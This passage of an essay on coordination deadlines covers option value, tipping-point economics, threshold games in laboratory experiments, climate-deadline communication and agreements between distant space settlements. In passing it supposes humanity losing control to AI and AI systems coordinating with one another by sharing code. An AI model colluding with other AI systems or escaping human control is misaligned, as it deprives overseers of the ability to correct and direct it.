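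Detection and investment were the conditions that most clearly favoured an agreement on ozone. CFCs mix through the whole atmosphere, so a country can measure everyone's emissions without entering anyone else's territory. Air samples also reveal past CFC production, while no comparable sample reveals past plutonium production. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries declared almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. The rise went unnoticed for about six years, which was tolerable for ozone but would be far too long for a secret arsenal.

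The hazard developed slowly enough to give governments years to negotiate, but the main CFCs last for decades in the air and keep destroying ozone long after production ends. The first cuts were too small to stop the damage. But the treaty let the parties tighten its limits by a large majority, without needing every country to ratify the change, and in 1990 they agreed to phase out the main CFCs altogether. This is close to the adjustable control that Parson recommends, except that governments kept the final decision instead of handing it to a technical agency.

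### Settlements that cannot talk in time

Communication would be the main obstacle to agreement between settlements around distant stars, since no signal travels faster than light. If two settlements are d light years apart, an offer and its reply take 2d years. The nearest star to the Sun is a little over four light years away, so five rounds of offers and replies would take more than forty years. At 100 light years, five rounds would take a thousand years.

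Enforcing an agreement would be slower still. News of a violation takes d years to arrive, and ships travelling at a fraction v of the speed of light then take d/v years to reach the violator. That gives the violator

d + d/v

years before anyone can intervene. For settlements 100 light years apart and ships at half the speed of light, this is 300 years. An economy growing by 1 per cent a year would be about twenty times larger by then, so whoever sends the ships has to prepare for an opponent much stronger than the one they can see.

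As in Hanson's race between colonists, the last good time for an agreement is therefore probably before anyone leaves, unless the settlers take the means of enforcement with them. Assadi mentions "treaty bots", which rivals would build together to enforce an agreement automatically. But each side would have to trust a machine that the other had helped to design. A 2015 programming contest showed how hard this could be. Contestants wrote harmless-looking code for a device that checks whether an object is a nuclear warhead, and the winner's program could make the device accept an object with very little fissile material as a warhead.

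Distance might also make agreement less necessary. Assadi worries about an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. A world government or strong coordination among many parties could prevent this. It could also be prevented if defence became so much easier than attack that each group could ignore its competitors. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them. Distance may offer similar protection in space, and in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach.

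If the floor is that every group can live by its own values, a strong defence could be enough. It would not be enough if the floor also requires that no settlement enslave its own people, because outsiders could neither stop a well-defended settlement from doing so nor bargain with it effectively. Defending settled territory also would not protect the unclaimed resources that competing colonists might burn.

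Assadi turns the three possibilities into a lower bound. If an evolutionary future is certain without any of them, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence)

where each probability assumes that the earlier possibilities have failed, and humanity survives without losing control to AI. If each possibility has a 40 per cent chance of coming about, the bound is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. To bring it below 1 per cent, one would need about 79 per cent confidence in each, or more than 99 per cent in one of them. The calculation is only as good as these guesses, but it shows how much confidence a dismissal of the danger requires.

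### Agreement may become easier

The ability to coordinate can also improve. Assadi considers two countries that both believe the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They could divide whatever they disagree about in that proportion and avoid the losses of war. In practice, each may hide its real strength because revealing it would help the enemy. The stronger country may also use its 60 per cent share to become stronger and then demand more.

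Technology might reduce both problems. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone prove that a claim is true without revealing anything else, so a country might one day prove, without disclosing where its nuclear forces are, that they could survive an attack. Reliable lie detectors could show that a leader means what she says. Automatic deposits could make promises more credible. Richer countries might also have less to gain from fighting, and people's values might converge as they learn more.

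Assadi does not count on any of this, since technology may help deception as much as honesty. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to coordinate almost perfectly by showing one another their code. Assadi replies that if those systems resemble today's, their code may be no more transparent to them than our brains are to us.

Better tools for reaching agreement would shorten the lead time, but they must arrive early enough for the parties to act before the substrate is gone. In the invented bay, the villages need four years to carry out a closure, so they must start by year 4. If tamper-proof scales arrive in year 5 and the villages then trust one another enough to close the bay in two years, they can start as late as year 6. Scales that arrive in year 7 are too late, because the stock will fall below its floor before the closure takes effect. Assadi gives reasons why coordination might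 become easier but no date by which it will, so an analyst cannot yet use those reasons to move a deadline.

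## Deciding how early to act under uncertainty

People who wait can learn more about a danger and build better tools for dealing with it, such as the tamper-proof scales that would let the villages trust one another. But the window for coordination may close before they finish. How early they should act depends on how likely that is and how bad it would be to act needlessly or too late.

### The value of keeping a choice open

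Economists first studied this problem in decisions about whether to develop wild land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) argued that when development is irreversible and its benefits are uncertain, leaving the land alone has a value that a comparison of expected benefits leaves out. Economists call this extra value *option value*, or quasi-option value. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year.

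Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument for land that people can develop now, develop later or preserve. Take an invented wetland where a town could build a port. In the next generation the port will be worth 60. The wetland will be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal odds, and the town will know which by then. If it had to choose today it would pick the port, because the wetland is worth only 50 on average. If it waits, it can keep the wetland when that is worth 100 and build the port otherwise, which is worth 80 on average. The option value is the difference of 20:

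option value = E[max(wetland, port)] − max(E[wetland], E[port])

Here E means the average over what might happen. The town should build now only if having the port a generation earlier is worth more than 20. This holds even if the town doesn't mind risk, but it requires the town to learn something while it waits. If nobody found out what the wetland was worth, the town would still be choosing between 50 and 60, and the option value would be zero.

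Fisher also showed that the same formula gives the value of postponing a business investment. A firm unsure of future prices may benefit from waiting to build a factory, even one that already looks profitable. The formula therefore applies to any irreversible step, including irreversible precautions.

### Precautions that people cannot undo

*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) describes the tension between acting early and waiting when pollution builds up over time. People who expect to learn more may want to pollute less now in case the damage is permanent, but they may also want to spend less on pollution controls in case the equipment turns out to be a waste. An OECD manual mentions fishing fleets as a common example of equipment with only one use. The villages could lose their fish for good if they wait, or be left with patrol boats nobody needs if they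 act early.

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) works through a case in which either effect can be the stronger one. A society emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton does $20 of damage every year it remains, and 2 per cent of the stock breaks down annually. Ending the emissions would cost $2 billion and, at a discount rate of 4 per cent, prevent damage with a present value of $2.5 billion, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours acting at once. But in ten years people will learn whether the yearly damage from then on is $10 or $30 a ton, which are equally likely, and at $10 ending the emissions isn't worth the cost.

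Waiting saves $1.330 billion on average, because the society pays later and perhaps never. It also allows an extra $1.243 billion of damage, so waiting is slightly better. Pindyck then changes the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Saved by waiting ($ billion) | Extra damage from waiting ($ billion) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait |
| Pollution breaks down half as fast | 1.330 | 1.492 | Act now |
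| Later damage is $0 or $40 a ton | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait |
| Both changes | 1.330 | 0.989 | Wait |

In the second row, longer-lasting pollution makes acting better than waiting, but only because each ton does harm for longer and so increases the total damage. If the yearly damage per ton were a sixth lower, the total would again be $2.5 billion, and waiting would be better by the same margin as before.

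The third row shows, less intuitively, that a wider range of possible damage with the same average strengthens the case for waiting. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". If the damage turns out to be high, the society adopts the policy whether or not it waited. It gains from having waited only if the damage turns out to be low, and a wider range increases that gain by making the low outcome lower.

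*Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* (Sims and Finnoff, 2016) reports that sunk costs often have a larger effect than irreversible damage, and re-examines that result for a tipping point that triggers such damage. The tipping point matters because in Pindyck's example people can still end the pollution ten years later at the same price, which they cannot do once the window has closed.

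### Act now or wait

Suppose a danger is real with probability 0.3. Acting always prevents the harm but brings a loss of 10, while missing the window on a real danger brings a loss of 100. If we wait, we learn whether the danger is real, but the window closes before we find out with probability q.

Acting now costs 10. People who wait pay nothing if the danger isn't real. If it is, they pay 10 when the window is still open and lose 100 when it has closed. The average cost of waiting is

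0.3 × [(1 − q) × 10 + q × 100] = 3 + 27q

This exceeds 10 when q is above about 26 per cent. If p is the probability that the danger is real, C the cost of acting and L the loss, people should act now when

q > (1 − p) × C / (p × (L − C))

The numerator is what they save, on average, by finding out that the danger isn't real. The denominator is what they lose, on average, if the window closes, beyond the cost of the precaution.

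| What changes | Cost of acting now | Average cost of waiting | Act now if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 3 + 27q | 26% |
| The loss is 1,000 | 10 | 3 + 297q | 2.4% |
| Waiting misses a real danger one time in five | 10 | 8.4 + 21.6q | 7.4% |
| People recover 6 of the 10 if the danger isn't real | 5.8 on average | 3 + 27q | 10% |
| The loss is 1,000 but the probability is only 0.03 | 10 | 0.3 + 29.7q | 33% |

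The third row matters for anyone who plans to rely on early-warning signals, since these can fail to appear. Even with a fairly good detector, the chance of missing a real danger removes most of the case for waiting, because people who miss one lose 100 even though the window was still open.

The fourth row shows the value of a precaution that people can partly undo. Cai (2020), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change*, credits Kolstad with the similar point that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it leaves more room to respond to new information. The last row has the same expected loss as the first, 30, but the danger is less likely and more severe. That raises the threshold, much as the good news principle would suggest, because waiting is now more likely to show that nobody needs to act.

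Given a yearly chance that the window closes, we can convert these thresholds into the longest study worth waiting for. If that chance is 3 per cent, the window has a 24 per cent chance of closing before a nine-year study ends, and a 26.3 per cent chance for a ten-year study. In the first row of the table, it is therefore worth waiting nine years but not ten. With a loss of 1,000, even a one-year study takes too long.

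These comparisons use average losses, so someone with a low risk tolerance should act sooner. When q is 20 per cent, waiting has the lower average loss, at 8.4, but leaves a 6 per cent chance of disaster.

### Thresholds that nobody can see

In the example, q is given, but for the climate it depends partly on how much people emit, and nobody knows exactly where the thresholds are.

*Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) models a policymaker who learns about the position of a threshold by watching how the climate responds in each period. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 2 and 4 °C of warming. At 2 °C, the next tenth of a degree carries a 5 per cent risk of crossing it. If the world reaches 3 °C safely, the threshold must lie between 3 and 4 °C, and the next tenth carries a 10 per cent risk. The policymaker can narrow the range only by risking a crossing,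 and each further step is riskier than the last.

In Lemoine and Traeger's simulations, the possibility of tipping raises the optimal carbon tax by an amount that grows over time, and lowers the optimal peak temperature by up to 0.5 °C. These changes matter for policy but fall far short of an immediate halt to emissions.

*The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (Cai, Judd and Lontzek, 2015) reports a larger effect. It estimates the social cost of carbon, the present value of the economic damage from emitting one more ton. A standard model without uncertainty gave $35. Adding random economic growth and a tipping point raised the figure for 2005 to $125, and other plausible assumptions about tipping gave $354. In the default cases, economic risk and climate risk each raised the cost sharply, but including both gave a figure between the two separate results. Because the risks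 interact, an analyst cannot add a fixed premium for each.

How much risk remains after warming stops depends on how a model represents the hazard. If there is a hidden threshold, as in the example with 2 to 4 °C, the risk stops growing once warming stops at 3 °C. But tipping might instead have some chance of happening in each year that the world stays that warm. At 0.5 per cent a year, the risk over a century is 39 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent it is about 10 per cent. Halting the warming would be enough if there is a threshold, but people might also need to reverse it if the risk recurs every year. It is hard to tell which model is right from a record with no tipping so far.

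Tankov (2025) finds that the best climate policy can alternate between strong and weak as the perceived danger rises and falls. In his model, people don't know how much carbon they can emit before a tipping point, and noisy measurements make it hard to tell whether they have passed it. They dislike cutting emissions before the tipping point but fear the consequences after it. A society that needs years to rebuild its energy system could not easily follow such a policy, so the lead time limits how much it can gain from reacting to new information.

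According to *The Uncertainty Premium of Climate Tipping Points* (Titton, 2026), it is difficult to assign any prior probability to many tipping points. An analyst can still work out the break-even value of q and ask whether the true value is likely to be above or below it. If one expert puts q at 40 per cent and another at 80, both should act now in the first row of the table. If their estimates are 10 and 40 per cent, the disagreement affects the decision, and narrowing it would be worth some effort.

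### Using the window and lengthening it

A partial measure may be better than either full action now or waiting. Suppose q is 40 per cent, so that acting now costs 10 and waiting costs 13.8 on average. If people could spend 2 to slow the danger and reduce q to 5 per cent while they study it, the average total cost would be 6.35, less than either alternative.

Buying patrol boats in advance lengthens the window for closing the bay, since the villages could then start later and still succeed. Preserving old reactors for future inspectors would also buy time. Such steps often cost little compared with a full precaution such as closing the bay, and they stay useful unless the danger turns out not to exist.

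Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* makes a related distinction between kinds of work. One reason to work later is that people are "nearsighted" about time, so early work on a specific danger may address the wrong one or duplicate work that others would have done anyway. Someone who spends a decade on the safety of one kind of AI system may learn afterwards that another kind mattered more.

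Other kinds of work are more valuable the earlier people do them. Changing course helps most before a movement has gone far in the wrong direction. Training is useful for the rest of a career. Recruiting and fundraising can increase the amount of work done later, and Ord thinks an early hour of movement building could produce a hundred extra hours. He also mentions research in which each step has to be finished before the next can start, though he is least sure how much weight to give this consideration.

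Ord guessed that specific research done early might be less than a tenth as valuable as the same research done later, while early work on growth or direction might be ten times as valuable as later work. He allowed exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible or attracts other researchers. Building up money, skills and influence early can delay the point of no return by giving people more ways to act, though it doesn't slow the danger itself.

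Ord based this advice on the AI forecasts available when he wrote the essay in July 2014. In one survey, the median expert gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, and the median date among a subgroup of leading researchers was 2050. These dates suggested that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. He recommended putting more effort into growth and direction over the next decade and more into direct research after that. That decade is over, so even on his original schedule the balance should have begun to shift toward direct research.

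The best time to switch from recruiting to research depends heavily on when the window closes. In a hypothetical example, ten people want to do as much direct research as they can before then. Their number grows by 15 per cent a year while they recruit and stays the same while they do research. If the window closes in year 25, they should recruit for 18 years and then do research for seven. That gives about 870 person-years of research, against 250 if they start research at once. If it closes in year 10, the best plan gives only 106 person-years, against 100 if they start at once. If they plan for year 25 but the window closes in year 15, they will have done no research.

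Now suppose they think the window is equally likely to close in year 15 or year 25. If they recruit until year 18, they get either no research or 870 person-years of it. If they switch to research in year 13, they get about 120 or 740 person-years, which is almost the same on average. The earlier switch is better if the first hundred person-years of research achieve more than the last hundred, as they usually would.

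In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that there is too little evidence to say when AI will begin to transform the world, and that this uncertainty should shape the whole portfolio of work. People working on the same risk don't all have to plan for the same date. Some can do research that would matter if the window is short, while others build up resources for a longer one.

### When the window may already be shut

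Suppose the villages learn that their fish stock is near the breeding floor, but can't tell whether it is just above or just below. The danger is now certain, but it may be too late to avert it. Closing the bay costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100 if the window is still open, so the closure is worth its cost if the chance that the window is open exceeds 10 per cent. Being probably too late is therefore a weak reason to give up on a cheap measure against a large loss.

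The villages could also spend 10 on retraining their crews, which would reduce the loss by 25 if the fish disappear. They must decide on both measures before they know whether the closure has worked.

| Chance that the window is open | Cheapest plan on average |
|---|---|
| Below 13% | Retrain the crews |
| 13% to 60% | Do both |
| Above 60% | Close the bay |

If they can afford only one, they should close the bay when the chance is above 25 per cent. Across most of the middle of the range, retraining is also worthwhile in case the closure fails.

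In *The Paris Agreement ten years later*, a European Central Bank working paper, Broeders and Mongelli similarly treat cutting emissions, adapting to the damage and restoring ecosystems as complements, and point out that delaying the cuts makes the other two more expensive. They are right as long as cuts still reduce the damage, which can be true even after the climate has crossed some thresholds. But at either end of the table, one of the three measures is no longer worth its cost.

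de Zeeuw and van der Ploeg, in *Climate Tipping and Economic Growth*, also combine prevention with preparation. When warming makes an economic catastrophe more likely, their model recommends saving extra capital to soften the blow, together with a carbon tax proportional to the *marginal hazard*. This is the amount by which more warming raises the chance of catastrophe, which can be small even when the chance itself is large. If a catastrophe has become almost certain whatever people emit, this part of the tax shrinks towards zero and the case for preparing remains. The tax would still have to cover the ordinary damage from emissions.

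In *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy*, Sims and Finnoff (2014) contrast avoiding a point of no return with "delaying the inevitable". Delay can be worth paying for. A coastal town that will eventually flood may gain forty years of use from a sea wall, and those years give people time to move away gradually. Planners should judge the wall by the value of those years, since the town will eventually flood anyway.

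When people are unsure whether the window is still open, they should start with forms of salvage that wouldn't close it. The villages could catch and sell the last fish before they disappear, but if the stock was still above the floor, this would make a possible loss certain. Retraining the crews doesn't reduce the stock, so it should come first.

### When the stakes are enormous

With a loss of 1,000, the lowest chance of closure that justified acting now fell from 26 per cent to 2.4 per cent. If the loss is the whole future of humanity, almost any chance is enough, and the same reasoning seems to justify almost any precaution against any imaginable danger.

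The economist Martin Weitzman made a version of this argument in his "dismal theorem". As Cai summarises it, the theorem shows that the amount worth paying to avoid a risk could be infinite if the possible damage has no upper limit. Suppose, for example, that there is a 10 per cent chance of losing 10, a 1 per cent chance of losing 100, a 0.1 per cent chance of losing 1,000, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. Any finite answer then depends on where the analyst ends the list, and she has almost no data about events that rare.

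Cai and colleagues think this difficulty weakens arguments for strong climate policy that rest on extreme disasters. They also show that such arguments are often unnecessary, because in their model tipping events that are bad but not catastrophic can make carbon emissions very costly. If moderate losses are enough to justify a precaution, we can decide to take it without knowing the probability of the worst losses.

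When the case for a precaution rests on enormous possible losses, the precaution itself may also do enormous harm. A measure that lowers the risk of one existential catastrophe by one in a million, but raises the risk of another by two in a million, makes the future worse in expectation, however much that future is worth. The direct cost of the measure hardly matters at such stakes, but its side effects do. A strong world government, for example, could prevent extinction but permanently lower the value of the future. High stakes therefore cannot justify a precaution until someone has examined its possible side effects.

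Resources are also limited. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, accepts that unknown tipping points favour earlier and stronger policy, then asks whether countries should cut greenhouse gas emissions to 1930 levels. He meant the question seriously, because someone has to say how much precaution is enough. If a hundred dangers all threaten the same immense loss, its size cannot help people choose among them, so they have to compare how much each precaution lowers the total risk for its cost.

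Discounting reduces the weight given to distant stakes, but the right discount rate is uncertain. Pindyck calculates that $100 of benefit a century from now is worth about $14 today at a rate of 2 per cent and only $2 at 4 per cent. If both rates are equally likely to be right, the expected value is about $8, compared with $5 at the average rate of 3 per cent. Uncertainty about the rate therefore gives the far future more weight than the average rate would, though still much less than it has without discounting.

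Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that, under a range of assumptions, high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it, because a greater danger also leaves less of a future to save. Suppose every century that humanity survives has the same value, and the risk of extinction is 20 per cent in every century. The future is then worth four centuries on average. Removing all the risk from this century raises that to five, a gain of one. If the risk is only 1 per cent per century, the future is worth 99 centuries, and removing this century's risk again gains exactly one.

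Removing this century's risk gains much more if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every later one, removing it now adds 200 centuries to the expected future. A lasting reduction is also worth more than a brief one. Halving a constant risk of 20 per cent for ever extends the expected future from four centuries to nine, while halving it for this century alone adds only half a century. Anyone who uses the size of the future to justify an expensive precaution therefore needs a reason to expect that later risks will be low, or that the precaution will keep working.

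## How announcing a deadline changes behaviour

When an analyst publishes a deadline, people may work together to meet it, ignore it, or hurry to take what they can before it arrives, and each response changes how much time is left. The analyst can no longer assume perfect coordination, because real parties need a reason to cooperate, though knowing exactly where a threshold lies can give them one.

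### Free riding with and without a threshold

Suppose five villages share the bay, and each can keep one boat in harbour. Doing so costs the village 4, and the fish it spares are worth 1 to each of the five villages. Each idle boat is therefore worth 5 to the villages together, but only 1 to the village that keeps it idle. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, because each village gains by sending its boat out whatever the others do, yet all five would be better off if they all cooperated by keeping their boats in harbour.

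Now suppose the stock collapses unless all five boats stay in harbour, and every village loses another 12 if it collapses. If the other four boats are idle, the fifth village loses far more than it gains by sending its boat out. This is a *coordination game*, in which each village does better by cooperating as long as enough others do.

| Boats that must stay in harbour | What the other four villages do | Payoff from keeping the boat in | Payoff from sending it out |
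|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | All keep theirs in | 1 | 4 |
| Five | All keep theirs in | 1 | −8 |
| Five | All send theirs out | −15 | −12 |
| Anywhere from one to five, equally likely | All keep theirs in | 1 | 1.6 |

The third row shows why the villages need to talk, since a village that expects the others to fish should fish too. In the last row, the fifth boat has only a one-in-five chance of mattering, so sending it out loses 12/5 = 2.4 on average and saves more than that. If every village reasons this way, no boat stays in harbour and the stock is certain to collapse.

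Uncertainty about the damage has no such effect. If the damage from a collapse could be 6 or 18, with equal odds, the average is still 12, so every expected payoff in the table stays the same.

The economist Scott Barrett (2012) concludes in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* that countries can easily coordinate on a treaty if they know the threshold for catastrophe and the benefit of avoiding it is high compared with the cost. Then, he writes, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". If the net benefit is lower, treaties typically achieve only modest emissions cuts, even when everyone knows the threshold.

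### Threshold games in the laboratory

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues had students play a game in groups of six. Each student started with €40 and, in each of ten rounds, could put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the account reached €120, the players kept whatever money they had left. If the account fell short, they lost all of that money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the group.

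A player who paid a fair share of the target gave €20 and had €20 left. A player in a group that contributed nothing would keep an average of €4 when the risk was 90 per cent, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent. Only the 90 per cent risk gave players a clear reason to pay. Half the groups facing it reached the target, compared with one in ten at 50 per cent and none at 10 per cent.

Some groups failed even though they knew the target and had a strong shared interest in reaching it. Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on the experiment, told the news agency IPS that these groups could learn and do better if they played again. People who fail to prevent an irreversible loss cannot use what they learned to try again.

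In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when players don't know the threshold. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten, without telling them that the game was related to climate. Each student could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. In the basic version, everyone lost €15 unless the group bought at least 150 chips. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

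In other versions, the loss was uncertain (anything from €10 to €20), the threshold was uncertain (anything from 100 to 200 chips), or both were. A computerised wheel picked the unknown amounts after the students had bought their chips.

| What was uncertain | Average proposed target | Average total pledged | Average number bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
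| The size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Students who didn't know the threshold promised more than the others but bought about half as much. Only four of their twenty groups bought enough chips to have any chance of escaping the loss, and the best chance was 20 per cent. When students knew the threshold, two groups failed, each because one student bought far fewer chips than promised.

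### How narrow the range has to be

Barrett and Dannenberg's model also gives the amount of uncertainty at which cooperation should break down. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range R chips wide, each extra chip reduces the chance of the loss by 1/R. That is worth €15/R to the buyer, plus the €0.05 that every chip pays. An expensive chip costs €1, so buying it is worthwhile only if

15/R + 0.05 ≥ 1

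which means that R can be at most 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested ranges on both sides of this line. They report on 500 students, again in groups of ten.

| Threshold (chips) | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
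|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Decisive if the group is one short | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With a range of 145 to 155, the other six groups still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. With 140 to 160, every group suffered the loss. (The results in the first and last rows match those of 2012 so closely that they probably come from the same groups, in which case they don't count as a repetition.)

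According to Climate Central, Barrett said that uncertainty about the climate threshold would have to fall almost to zero, which it never can. In the model, uncertainty doesn't have to fall that far. If missing the threshold cost each student €150 instead of €15, the dividing line would be 158 chips, and buying would be worthwhile even with a range of 100 to 200. How much uncertainty is compatible with cooperation depends on the size of the loss compared with the cost of preventing it, so a percentage from the laboratory can't be applied directly to the climate or a fishery.

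Better science usually narrows the estimated range for a threshold gradually, after people have already failed to cooperate for years. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether a late warning would help. They had 240 people play a version of Milinski's game that included pledges. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly learned a narrower range, either $84 to $156 or $108 to $132.

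Nine of the ten groups that knew the threshold contributed at least $120. Three of ten did so with no warning, four of ten with the vague warning and seven of ten with the precise one. The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but with only ten groups of each kind, the difference between three and seven successes could be chance. Only two of the ten groups with the precise warning reached $132, the amount that would have made them safe. Split equally, that was $22 per player over the whole game, $2 more than for $120.

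### From students to governments

The students knew their payoffs and the odds exactly, and in these games they all had the same amount to spend. Governments don't know the odds, and their costs, losses and wealth differ. They also answer to voters and industries that may profit from delay. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a wide range of possible thresholds weakens each party's reason to act, but poor evidence of how any particular negotiation will end.

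Hurlstone and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which players contributed more with an uncertain threshold than with none. They also describe one in which an interim target halfway through made groups modestly more likely to meet the final target.

In *Governance of Earth system tipping points*, a section of the *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, Milkoreit and Willcock (2025) argue that uncertainty strengthens the case for precaution. This is true for a group as a whole. In the chip game, a group should buy 150 chips if it knows the threshold is 150, and 200 if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. But the same uncertainty makes each student want to buy fewer chips.

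An adviser who knows only that the threshold lies between 100 and 200 might be tempted to announce that it is 150. If the students believed her and bought 150 chips, about half the groups would avoid the loss, whereas groups that knew only the range almost always failed. But the other half would suffer the loss despite doing as she asked, and few people would believe her next figure.

Barrett and Dannenberg recommend adding a penalty that people design themselves. With a threshold between 100 and 200, a student who buys 10 chips while everyone else buys 20 saves €10 and loses €2 on average. A fine of more than €8 for buying fewer than 20 would make it worthwhile to cooperate fully, even if nobody knows the threshold. The Montreal Protocol similarly restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

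### The dispute over climate deadlines

The researchers who calculated 2035 as a point of no return for climate action wanted the date to influence politicians. In the European Geosciences Union's 2018 press release *Deadline for climate action*, Matthias Aengenheyster called the time information in such a date "very useful" for the debate about urgency. His colleague Henk Dijkstra hoped a deadline would "stimulate the sense of urgency to act".

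The release gives the probability of success, the assumed pace of the energy transition, and the years that faster action or carbon removal would gain. But its opening sentence says that after 2035 warming is "unlikely" to stay below 2 °C. That doesn't follow from the study, in which the moderate policy still has an even chance of success if it starts in 2040. Readers could easily mistake 2035 for the point where success becomes improbable.

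Deadlines may build support for climate action, according to an experiment by Patrice Kohl and colleagues on messages that gave people twelve years to act (*Deadlines may be effective in building support for climate change action*, 2021). But publishing a deadline doesn't guarantee that people know it. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, had said that emissions must peak by 2025 for a realistic chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C. The Tyndall Centre's *MPs and public overestimate time left for climate action, study finds* reports that both British legislators and the public thought there was more time than that.

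*Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) also focuses its criticism on the twelve-year deadline. In 2018 the IPCC reported that, at the current rate, warming would probably reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052. Newspapers took the early end of that range and reported that twelve years were left to prevent a catastrophe. Asayama and colleagues expect most of the damage from warming to be intermittent or gradual, so they fear that people will stop believing climate scientists if the date passes with no visible disaster.

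They also expect politicians to extend the deadline instead of meeting it. Politicians could let warming exceed the limit temporarily and judge success only by the final temperature. They could also cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, which would delay warming without reducing emissions. If nobody later removed the carbon, the cooling would have to continue indefinitely. A countdown may also lead people to overlook whether a policy is fair, or to accept authoritarian measures in the name of an emergency.

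Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, similarly argue that the language of tipping points conveys urgency without helping people decide what to do. One review put the threshold for a collapse of the Atlantic circulation between 1.4 and 8 °C of warming, and there may be no exact threshold, because chance decides the outcome in some models. Kopp and colleagues think that floods and heatwaves, which people can see, are more likely to lead to new policy.

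Few studies have directly tested how announcing a deadline changes behaviour. In a British survey, people knew less about tipping points than about climate change in general, and were more doubtful that society could respond effectively. But in an experiment, people who read about tipping points felt no less able to control climate change than people who read about gradual warming. This result counts equally against the fear that such language makes people give up and the hope that it moves them to act.

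### After the date has passed

Kohl and colleagues tested a deadline that was still years away, while Asayama and colleagues worry mostly about what happens after a deadline passes, so they could both be right. Nobody seems to have run an experiment on how people react when a climate deadline passes, but real deadlines have passed. In 2017 seven prominent figures in climate policy warned in a *Nature* essay, "Three years to safeguard our climate", that the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions kept rising, or even stayed level, after 2020, as Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) recounts. Emissions fell during the pandemic in 2020 and then rose again. Anyone who took the warning literally would have concluded that the 2 °C goal was almost out of reach, fifteen years before the date that Aengenheyster and colleagues gave for the moderate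 policy.

Surveys give only indirect evidence about lost trust. Stanford University's *Trust in Scientists* reports that 72 per cent of Americans in 2006 had at least moderate trust in what scientists said about the environment, compared with 74 per cent in 2020. Trust had therefore survived decades of warnings, but most of the best-known deadlines had not yet passed.

A deadline can also pass harmlessly because people listened. The invented bay holds 10,000 tonnes of fish, and an analyst warns that the villages must start work on a closure by year 4. Alarmed, they immediately cut their overfishing from 1,000 tonnes a year to 500. The four years of preparation now use up 2,000 tonnes instead of 4,000, so the villages can wait until the stock falls to 4,000 tonnes, in year 12. In year 5 a sceptic could say that the bay is fine and so the analyst was wrong, but her warning was correct and gained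 the villages eight years.

*Social dynamics can delay or prevent climate tipping points* (Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch, 2025) builds this kind of response into a climate model. People in the model decide whether to cut emissions by comparing the cost with the damage they perceive and by copying one another. If they learn from one another fast enough, they can delay or avoid the tipping point. The researchers call the model a simplified tool, not a forecast, but it illustrates why a date calculated by assuming that behaviour stays fixed may be wrong once people know about it.

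### When a deadline starts a race

People may also respond to a deadline by taking as much as they can before it arrives. Suppose the villages announce that they will close the bay in four years, and every crew fishes harder until then. If overfishing rises from 1,000 to 1,500 tonnes a year, the fleet removes 6,000 tonnes during the preparations, so the stock at the point of no return is 8,000 tonnes instead of 6,000. The window shrinks from four years to sixteen months. The villages can reduce the temptation by limiting catches from the day they announce the closure and by basing future fishing rights on catches from earlier years.

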